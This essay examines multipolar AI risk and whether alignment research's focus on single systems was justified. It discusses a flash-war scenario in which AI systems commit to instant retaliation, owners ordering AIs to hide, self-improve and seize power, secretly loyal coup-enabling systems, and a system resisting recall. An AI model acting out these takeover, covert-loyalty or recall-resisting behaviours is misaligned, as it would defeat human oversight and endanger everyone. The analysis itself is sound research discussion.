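Clifton offered a test case by changing Critch's war story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His version needs no malfunctioning warning system and no serious misalignment:

1. Leaders on both sides hand over most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely competent at them.
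2. The systems, which are mostly aligned, commit themselves to retaliate instantly. They tell their leaders and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe.
3. Something triggers the commitments.
4. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best chance is to leave the systems in charge. The systems are bad at bargaining and unsure how determined the other side is, so they fight on until humanity dies out or can't recover.

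Everyone in the story does what they think best for their own side. Clifton asked Shulman which part he found least plausible.

Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected that an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction would not be awful at forecasting the risk of doing so. Bargaining could still fail and destroy both countries, but on average this shouldn't surprise leaders, because the AI should have given them calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

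Part of this answer is convincing. An adviser that is bad at bargaining can still warn people about this if it knows its own limits, which is often easier than bargaining well. For example, nearly everyone who can't fly a plane knows that they can't.

Nobody can directly check whether forecasts are well calibrated for an event that has never happened. Suppose one commitment carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophic war each year and another carries 1%. The chance of ten peaceful years is about 99% with the first and about 90% with the second, so leaders can learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about which commitment they have made. Forecasts of smaller crises can be tested, but a system could be good at those and still wrong about the largest one. Even a correct forecast might not help. If a leader and their successors each accept a 1% annual risk because it looks small, the total risk over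 thirty years is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30).

Clifton replied that he was less sure than Shulman that leaders would delegate wisely. Leaders might see that the systems beat people in many other fields and wrongly conclude that they are better at this one too. Competition could make leaders eager to use the systems before anyone had tested them properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. Clifton added that leaders might be able to judge the systems correctly only if researchers on AI cooperation had already built realistic simulations of conflicts, tools for seeing how one system reasons about another, and norms for settling disputes. That would reverse Kosoy's order, since people would have to do much of the cooperation research before they could safely delegate the rest.

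Clifton said it might be technically possible for leaders to recall the systems, but they might not want to in the middle of a war, for fear that interrupting their own systems would make them lose to a faster opponent.

There is some reason to think the time for human decisions is shrinking. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, states in its editors' introduction that AI, autonomous systems and drones are already "compressing decision cycles" in combat, though this is a general statement, not a measurement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists greater speed, shorter decision times and a smaller human role among the factors that open new paths to unintended nuclear escalation.

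This has limits, because missiles take time to arrive however quickly a computer decides. Handing nuclear launches to a machine also comes close to deciding to attack, so a government has reason to put it off until it is confident it is under attack. AI could even give leaders more time, for instance by making early warning more reliable. But a conflict could also begin with two automated systems fighting each other through computer networks. Within seconds, they could accidentally break into a nuclear command system and make one side think the other was preparing a first strike. Leaders would then have minutes to judge a situation neither side had chosen.

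### Many owners of obedient systems

In the flash war scenario, leaders mean well. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) considers what happens when many people own systems that obey orders and one of the owners doesn't mean well. Herd expects the first highly capable systems to follow instructions rather than pursue the good of humanity, partly because this seems easier to build and partly because the people in charge like power and prefer their own values. He then expects such systems to spread, including ones that can improve themselves, and thinks that sooner or later someone will tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over.

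Herd thinks good network security wouldn't be enough to stop this, because a hidden system could use robots to build its own factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and work on new weapons until one was good enough. He describes the situation as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins.

The chance of avoiding an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has a 0.5% chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody attacks in twenty years is about 61% with five owners (0.995^100) and below 1% with fifty. One of Herd's readers thought having more owners might help, because everyone else would unite against an attacker. For fifty owners to have the same 61% chance, this deterrent would have to make each of them ten times less likely to attack.

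For some owners, the situation may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an owner values ruling the world at 1, sharing it peacefully at 0.9 and being conquered at 0, and that attacking first succeeds 80% of the time. If q is the chance that somebody else will attack, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − q) and attacking is worth 0.8, so the owner is better off waiting unless q is above about 11%. Aligned advisers could help a lot here by showing each owner that the others weren't preparing to strike. They wouldn't stop an owner who valued peace at less than 0.8. That owner would attack in any case, and a loyal system would help.

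The loyalty of AI systems is therefore part of the danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace the soldiers and officials they once needed for a coup with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also build systems that were secretly loyal to himself. Such a system would be well aligned with its principal and would advise him on how to seize power.

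Herd's readers made several other suggestions. One argued that if people had solved the problem of getting AI to follow instructions, an owner could tell an AI to do the right thing, so it would be enough for a coalition of owners to give that order. Another pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advisers, who would say so if a fight for supremacy would obviously end in disaster. A third doubted that attack had such an advantage over defence outside biotechnology.

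Herd then added that people couldn't survive indefinitely alongside even a handful of superintelligent systems unless the systems found ways to coordinate that no human had thought of. His main hope was that the danger would become obvious to the first people who talked to a superhuman AI and thought about world politics. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on AI development, share the benefits widely to win over other governments, and use their AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Later they would use it to work out how to build an AI that served everyone's values, and hand control to that new AI before somebody ruthless took over the first one.

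So Herd, who doubted that alignment would save people, ended up relying on an argument close to Shulman's. In both, a few leaders learn the truth from an honest machine and act together in time. Herd hoped this would happen, while Shulman thought it likely.

### Preventing others from building

An older proposal does not require agreement. The first group with an aligned and very powerful system would use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. People in the field call this a "pivotal act". The usual example is a swarm of microscopic machines that melts the specialized chips other projects need. One of Herd's readers noted that people use the term both for taking permanent control of the world and for merely preventing others from taking it for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier.

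A pivotal act is simplest in a fast takeoff, when the first system is far ahead of everything else and nobody has time to react. In a slow takeoff, Herd argues, the first system couldn't do anything so dramatic. It would have to hack rival projects' computers to sabotage them, then monitor the world closely to prevent new projects. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A company's managers might also lack the nerve to try. Another reader thought companies wouldn't see it as their business to block anyone, and that doing so would probably be illegal. A government would be more willing, but its attempt would be more likely to start a war.

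A reader saw an apparent contradiction between saying that the first to attack wins and saying that a pivotal act is too hard. To win, an attacker must stop others from building new systems, which is itself a pivotal act. One reply was that a pivotal act can be possible but difficult and bloody. Cautious people may keep putting it off until it is bloodier still, and the worst actor may be the one who finally does it. This reply seems reasonable, because attacks may not work in the early years, and once they do, several owners may be able to carry them out, so the careful group that was slightly ahead has no special advantage.

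Trying for a pivotal act may also be dangerous before anyone can carry it out. Salib worries that if one nation or coalition looked close to securing control of the future, its rivals might respond in ways that caused a catastrophe. The more open a slow takeoff is, the more notice rivals will have. A secret project might avoid provoking them, but it would have to stay secret for years.

Herd later moved further towards agreements between governments in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, where he drafted a comment for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He expected the US government to notice that advanced AI mattered for national security and to pursue it. If it did so soon enough, it might work with China, or less plausibly alone, to slow the spread of such systems. A joint restriction might achieve what a pivotal act would with much less risk of provoking a war, but the two governments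 would have to trust each other enough to agree to it.

### Whether the help comes in time

Aligned systems can only help with coordination problems that are still unsolved when the systems arrive. Shulman said that the more important coordination problems seem to come early, between people who are still developing AI. He meant this as an objection to technical research on groups of AI agents, which he thought aligned systems could do once they were smart, but it also limits what those systems can contribute. If two companies have no aligned system because they skipped an alignment method to win a race, they can't ask one to end the race. Current models can help a little by drafting agreements or looking for violations, but they can't make a rival's promise trustworthy.

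The systems may also be only slightly better than people at coordination when people hand power to them. One participant in a related discussion expects this because he thinks skill at coordinating won't come automatically with intelligence. He finds it reassuring, since weak coordinators can't form a perfect coalition against humanity. But weak coordinators may also be less help in settling the world's disputes.

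AI may well become skilled at war and commerce before it becomes skilled at bargaining, because a simulated battle has a winner and a company has a profit figure, while a negotiation whose effects appear over decades is hard to score. Leaders would then have good reason to trust AI with fighting or trading before they could trust it to keep the peace. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that good bargaining help arrives and a 10% chance that leaders irrevocably hand over decisions to AI. Help would come first about two times in three. Doubling the chance of help arriving, or halving the chance of a handover, would raise that to about four times in five.

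Both rates depend partly on work that people can do now. The tests and simulations Clifton describes would bring reliable help sooner, and rules that preserve people's ability to recall military systems would delay the handover. Neither requires solving alignment first, although a rule allowing recall does little if the system resists being recalled.

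## Did this argument justify the focus on single systems?

Most technical work on alignment has dealt with one system and one principal. Its defenders say the world needs this work at any takeoff speed. Even if they are right, researchers may have chosen it for some other reason, and it may not have deserved so much of their attention.

An argument can be true without being the reason for a decision or showing that the decision was right. Suppose a town hired forty brake engineers because the local college teaches only brakes. When visitors ask about this, the mayor tells them that no road is safe without working brakes. He is right, but that isn't why the town hired the engineers, and the town may still be making a mistake by having nobody work on junctions.

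*utopia in the fog*, a 2017 essay, described a large imbalance between work on single systems and work on multiple systems. It listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at Berkeley, and every AI student its author knew of in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, as focused on single systems. Its author could name only three researchers working on multiple systems, and one of them, Bostrom, seemed mostly interested in a single superintelligence. This was one person's impression, but nobody who replied to the essay disputed it.

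### Beliefs about takeoff

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. They mainly disagreed about locality, meaning whether one project could improve its AI so quickly that it outgrew everybody else. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected improvements to spread among many developers. If Yudkowsky was right, the goals of one system would determine what happened to everyone, and it made sense to study that system and little else.

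Someone who asked other effective altruists for advice in 2021 described reasoning this way. The questioner had expected a fast takeoff and a unipolar world for years, and had set priorities to match. These were to get the leading companies to care about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because people would get only one attempt. The questioner was less sure about alerting governments, which might be tempted to take over the companies if they learned how powerful AI would be.

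By 2021 the questioner was at least half convinced that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, and was much less sure what to do. A rigorous solution to alignment seemed less necessary, and alignment itself might be easier. The questioner now worried more that competition would lead companies to abandon their precautions. Byrnes answered that alignment research was a top priority either way, and the questioner agreed that it was one of the top priorities, but thought the best technical work would shift from abstract theories of ideal agents to neural networks. So this person's beliefs about takeoff changed what kind of alignment research to do and how important it was relative to other work, but not whether to do any.

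Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on English aristocrats. Millidge wrote in January 2026 that until recently most discussion of AI had assumed a single ruling AI, often without saying so.

Millidge doubts the assumption. For a lead to turn into dominance, he argues, the leader's AI has to double its ability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If ability grows exponentially,

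growth during the lead = 2^(length of lead ÷ doubling time)

With a seven-week lead, the leader's AI becomes about 560 trillion times more capable before its rivals start if its capability doubles every day, but only about 1.45 times more capable if it doubles every three months. According to Millidge, Yudkowsky's early writing assumed that an AI would think about as fast as a computer chip runs, and therefore that doubling times would be between seconds and hours. Today's models think millions of times more slowly than that, and training a successor takes three to six months.

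Millidge also noticed that the expectation of a single ruling AI was strongest in the field's earliest days and when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors. As several companies caught up, more people began to assume a world with many systems. This fits the idea that beliefs about leads and takeoff shaped what people studied. But he added that someone who expects a single winner would also predict a close race, so the present race doesn't settle who was right.

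### Models with one agent

A second possible cause is the mathematical model that researchers used. In decision theory, a rational agent has a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum covers every possible outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a. The formula contains one agent with one set of goals. Other agents can change the probabilities, as the weather can, but they don't make choices in the model. Someone who starts from this formula will naturally ask which U to give the agent and what happens if U is slightly wrong, and both questions concern a single system.

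According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risk from AI, this way of thinking entered the field in the 2000s, when researchers replaced speculation about the future with decision theory and Bayesian reasoning. They found many possible problems by imagining such agents at work in the real world. Drexler complained in 2019 that studies of superintelligence had typically modelled it as a rational agent directed by a utility function.

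But utility functions can also describe worlds with many agents. The farms' agents and the teams in the 2013 race model all maximize expected utility, and economists have long used the same assumption to study whole markets. So the expected utility model helps explain why researchers worried about systems with the wrong goals, but it explains less well why they studied one system at a time. According to the history, AI research as a whole was also moving towards rational agents in those years, so safety researchers may simply have adopted the usual tools of their field.

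### Simpler causes

*Utopia in the fog* argued that the idea of a single superintelligence had spread because it was simple and striking, and because people wanted to seem up to date. As evidence, it noted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 reviews on Amazon, while Hanson's book about a world of many emulated minds had 30. Those counts are a sign of which idea reached the public, but researchers may not choose problems the way readers choose books.

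Another cause appears in Critch's November 2020 survey, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch recalled that in 2011 a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had convinced him that deep learning would probably take off. Unlike Ng, he expected this to create a need for a lot of alignment work. He mentions neither a fast takeoff nor utility functions in this account. He also wrote that many people, himself included, study one person and one AI as a first step towards understanding a society with many of both. Researchers in most subjects start with the simplest case without needing a forecast to justify it.

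### Christiano's reasons in 2017

Christiano's reply to *utopia in the fog* shows that at least one prominent researcher valued single-system alignment without expecting a single dominant AI. He found it strange that the essay contrasted superintelligence with a world of many agents, since he expected many superintelligent systems by default. He thought the world would gradually become coordinated enough to be reasonably described as one entity, but that superintelligent systems would arrive long before then. He didn't think any of this made much difference to the importance of alignment research.

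He gave several reasons:

- **Competition makes alignment urgent.** The essay had warned of arms races. Christiano answered that this was a standard argument for alignment work, because without pressure to adopt new AI systems people could take their time.
- **Competition need not destroy human values.** He thought evolution favours agents that are patient and want resources. It might remove some selfish values, but would leave people's preferences about distant generations mostly unchanged. Someone who wants a future full of music can save as patiently as someone who wants one full of factories.
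- **The exception is alignment itself.** Evolution might favour particular values if people couldn't delegate reliably, or if systems with stable values were very expensive to build. Christiano bet against this, and said that understanding it was precisely the alignment problem.
- **People will get better at avoiding conflict.** He expected them to improve at enforcing deals and foreseeing the results of a war, and was willing to bet that conflict would become less intense in the long run. How much effort to spend on speeding this up was, for him, an open question.
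- **Many systems raise the standard.** An aligned system has to perform nearly as well as its unaligned competitors, or new institutions have to make up the difference. He saw this as the main change that a multipolar world makes to alignment work.

The essay's objection was that rivals who know exactly how bad a war would be can still end up in an arms race, because each fears the other's intentions, which are easy to hide. Better technology also helps people conceal weapons. Cyberweapons are harder to count now than missiles were in the 1970s. Christiano accepted that knowing the consequences of war wouldn't end arms races, but hoped that automated inspections would make treaties easier to enforce.

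The author also objected that a good society of many agents isn't just one good agent copied many times. Christiano asked which features of a multi-agent world changed the technical problem, since people want a system to do what they want whether or not it is powerful enough to rebuild the universe. He argued that alignment is necessary, while the author denied that it is sufficient, so both could be right.

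Christiano did not use the argument to defend near-exclusive attention to alignment. He wrote that it was "totally plausible" that some projects to improve coordination would do more good. He also guessed that he agreed with the essay more than most people working on alignment did. If so, many of them may have had other reasons for doing the same work, and his reply is weak evidence about their reasons.

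### Telling the explanations apart

The dates are some evidence that this argument was not the original reason for the focus on single systems. Researchers were already studying single agents in the 2000s, and Christiano's reply came in 2017. But he may well have held the view for years, and he presented the case for alignment as a set of "standard arguments" that still held without the assumption of a single superintelligence.

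The kind of work people did is better evidence of their reasons than the number of systems they studied. A researcher who expects only one attempt has reason to look for a theory that will work the first time. One who follows Christiano will look for methods that keep aligned systems competitive, and one guided mainly by utility functions will try to specify the right goals. A research group's early plans might show which of these reasons it had. Yudkowsky's advice to assume an all-powerful system complicates this test, because a cautious engineer could follow that advice without expecting a fast takeoff.

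A survey could also help if it asked people when they chose their work and what they believed at the time. Suppose that among researchers who had expected one dominant AI, 90% chose single-system alignment. If 85% of those who had expected many systems chose it too, takeoff beliefs would explain little of that choice, but if only 40% did, they would explain a lot. The survey would have to include people who left for government or economics, because a survey of current alignment researchers would miss anyone who changed their mind and left.

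Commercial demand probably explains much of the more recent growth. Companies sell assistants that serve one user at a time and must do what that user wants. A company that trains a chatbot today can work on single-system alignment without any view on existential risk, whatever drew a few theorists to the problem in 2008.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

The focus on single systems may or may not have been a good use of people's time, whatever caused it. In his 2020 survey, Critch gave ten existing research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent AI risks on the scale of human extinction, and for how neglected they were. He called the scores entirely subjective.

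| Research area | What it studies | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making an AI's reasoning understandable to people | One person, one AI | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Making AI systems and their makers answerable | Many people, many AIs | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | Many people, one AI | 7 | 5 |
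| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | One person, one AI | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness | Preventing unfair decisions by AI | Many people, one AI | 6 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | Keeping an AI from doing damage while it pursues a task | One person, one AI | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and decisions | No people, one AI | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training AI systems that interact | No people, many AIs | 2 | 4 |
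| Preference learning | Learning what people want | One person, one AI | 1 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable in new situations | No people, one AI | 1 | 3 |

Critch's ranking doesn't simply favour research on many systems. Interpretability, which he placed in the setting with one person and one AI, ties for the highest score, while training many AI systems together gets only 2. He feared that such training would mainly help companies deploy fleets of machines, and that machines that cooperate well might leave people out. He valued interpretability partly because rival institutions that can understand each other's AI systems will find it easier to cooperate.

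The low score for preference learning is the main challenge to the focus on single systems, because learning what a person wants is close to the centre of alignment. Critch thought companies would do this research anyway, to sell products and place advertisements. He scored its neglect at 5 for 2015 and 1 for 2020, and expected 0 by 2030. He also worried that alignment progress in general would lead to earlier release dates, and thought it unhelpful to existential safety apart from its educational value.

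Instead, he wanted computer scientists to anticipate what the public would demand of AI and show that it was possible. Suppose a legislature wants banks to explain why their software refuses a loan. The banks can call the demand unreasonable if nobody has a working method, but that excuse is much weaker if researchers have already published one. Companies can delay far longer if the method arrives ten years after the demand than if it arrives one year after.

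Critch thinks computational social choice matters because, once companies sell alignable AI widely, events would move too quickly for people to follow, and algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. He called it a "terrible idea" to leave the design of these arrangements to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied the subject couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. Kosoy's suggestion of asking an aligned system to design cooperative AI faces the same difficulty.

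### The dispute over the next researcher

Christiano replied that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to build powerful ones that try to do things nobody wants. He asked whether Critch rejected this because he expected developers to gain that control anyway, because he expected them to refuse to release systems without it, or because he thought other dangers were larger.

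Critch mostly answered that other dangers were larger. He wrote that giving every person a more powerful and loyal agent is like turning up the volume on everyone at once, and doesn't make society healthier. He wanted systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see what they were doing and judge whether it was fair. He attributed more of his estimated chance of failure to problems of this kind than to systems misaligned with their users, and he believed that work on such problems was needed to bring the risk below about 1% to 3%.

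Christiano shared the concern about society becoming too complicated for people to understand, but thought people could use AI systems that represented their interests and helped them influence events. Making such systems is a problem of aligning one system with one person. He also considered it very important to improve laws and institutions directly, which probably wouldn't look like AI research, and to make AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society, such as drafting agreements. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either. When another participant asked why he would put all his hopes on one plan, Christiano said he wasn't doing that. He wanted to know why Critch thought the alternative was so much more important even before considering how neglected it was.

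Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, attributed the disagreement to different estimates of risk. He thought companies already had strong incentives to avoid alignment failures, so he had put the chance of an existentially bad one at about 10% if nobody worked on alignment specifically out of concern for the long-term future. Critch might accept that figure, in which case they would disagree about whether ordinary government would handle the remaining problems. Shah was much more optimistic that it would.

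Critch published his essay on multipolar failure in March 2021, about four months after the ranking. Shah found its production web story plausible, but noted that it required failures of both coordination and alignment. Removing either failure, or making it much less bad, would make the story implausible. He guessed that, other things being equal, the next technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment, but he thought this mattered less for any particular person than which subject interested them more.

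Part of the argument was about what Critch was claiming. He complained that when he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing for the next researcher to work on, people took him to mean that nobody should work on it. One reader replied that Critch had advised deep-thinking researchers at the margin not to work on making alignment easier, which sounds much the same to a student choosing a thesis. Critch's claims about the best use of the next researcher are compatible with Christiano's claims about what is necessary, but people who moved between the two without noticing could easily think they conflicted.

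### What necessity can justify

If a good outcome requires both alignment and coordination, the fact that alignment is necessary is not a reason to prioritize it over coordination. Suppose the chance of achieving alignment is 80%, the chance of achieving coordination is 50%, and the two are independent. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the total, while raising the chance of coordination by one point adds 0.8. If both improvements take the same effort, working on coordination helps more.

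The advice reverses if either alignment or coordination is enough, as Shah suggested for the production web. The chance of a good outcome is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point still adds 0.5 points to this, but doing the same for coordination adds only 0.2. So concentrating on alignment looks better in the case where alignment isn't necessary, since coordination alone could prevent the disaster.

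Each extra researcher also tends to achieve less as a subject gets crowded. Suppose a hundred researchers are available and both alignment and coordination have to be solved. If n of them work on alignment, the chance of solving it is n/(n + 25). Society has some chance of managing coordination without researchers' help, and m researchers working on it close a fraction m/(m + 25) of the gap between that chance and certainty. These formulas are invented, but they illustrate what the choice depends on.

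| Researchers on alignment / coordination | Good outcome if society copes alone 50% of the time | Good outcome if society copes alone 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 40% | 72% |
| 90 / 10 | 50% | 73% |
| 65 / 35 | 57% | 69% |
| 50 / 50 | 56% | 64% |

Alignment is necessary in both columns. In the right-hand column, putting nearly everyone on alignment is about right. In the left-hand column, moving the first ten people to coordination adds ten points, and about a third of the researchers should work on it. The case for focusing almost entirely on alignment therefore depends on the belief that governments, courts and markets will mostly cope. Shah believes this and Critch does not, but neither could cite a measurement to support his view.

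The example treats the two kinds of work as separate, which they aren't. Honest AI advisers might raise society's chance of coping, as Shulman expects, and that would favour alignment. If alignment progress brings powerful systems forward, as Critch fears, it might lower that chance. Researchers aren't interchangeable either. A mathematician who moves from alignment to treaty law may contribute very little, so it could be right for nearly all the mathematicians to study single systems, provided that enough lawyers, economists and officials work on the rest. In 2017, *utopia in the fog* reported that only a few researchers in and around effective altruism worked on the rest, and that most academic work on many-agent systems dealt with practical matters such as traffic networks.

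Shah's remark about interest supports letting people work on what they find absorbing, because someone who is three times as productive in one subject should usually stay there even if another is twice as important. But interests depend partly on what supervisors teach and what funders pay for. If a field has trained nearly all its students on single systems, their preference for studying single systems is poor evidence that the field has divided its effort well.
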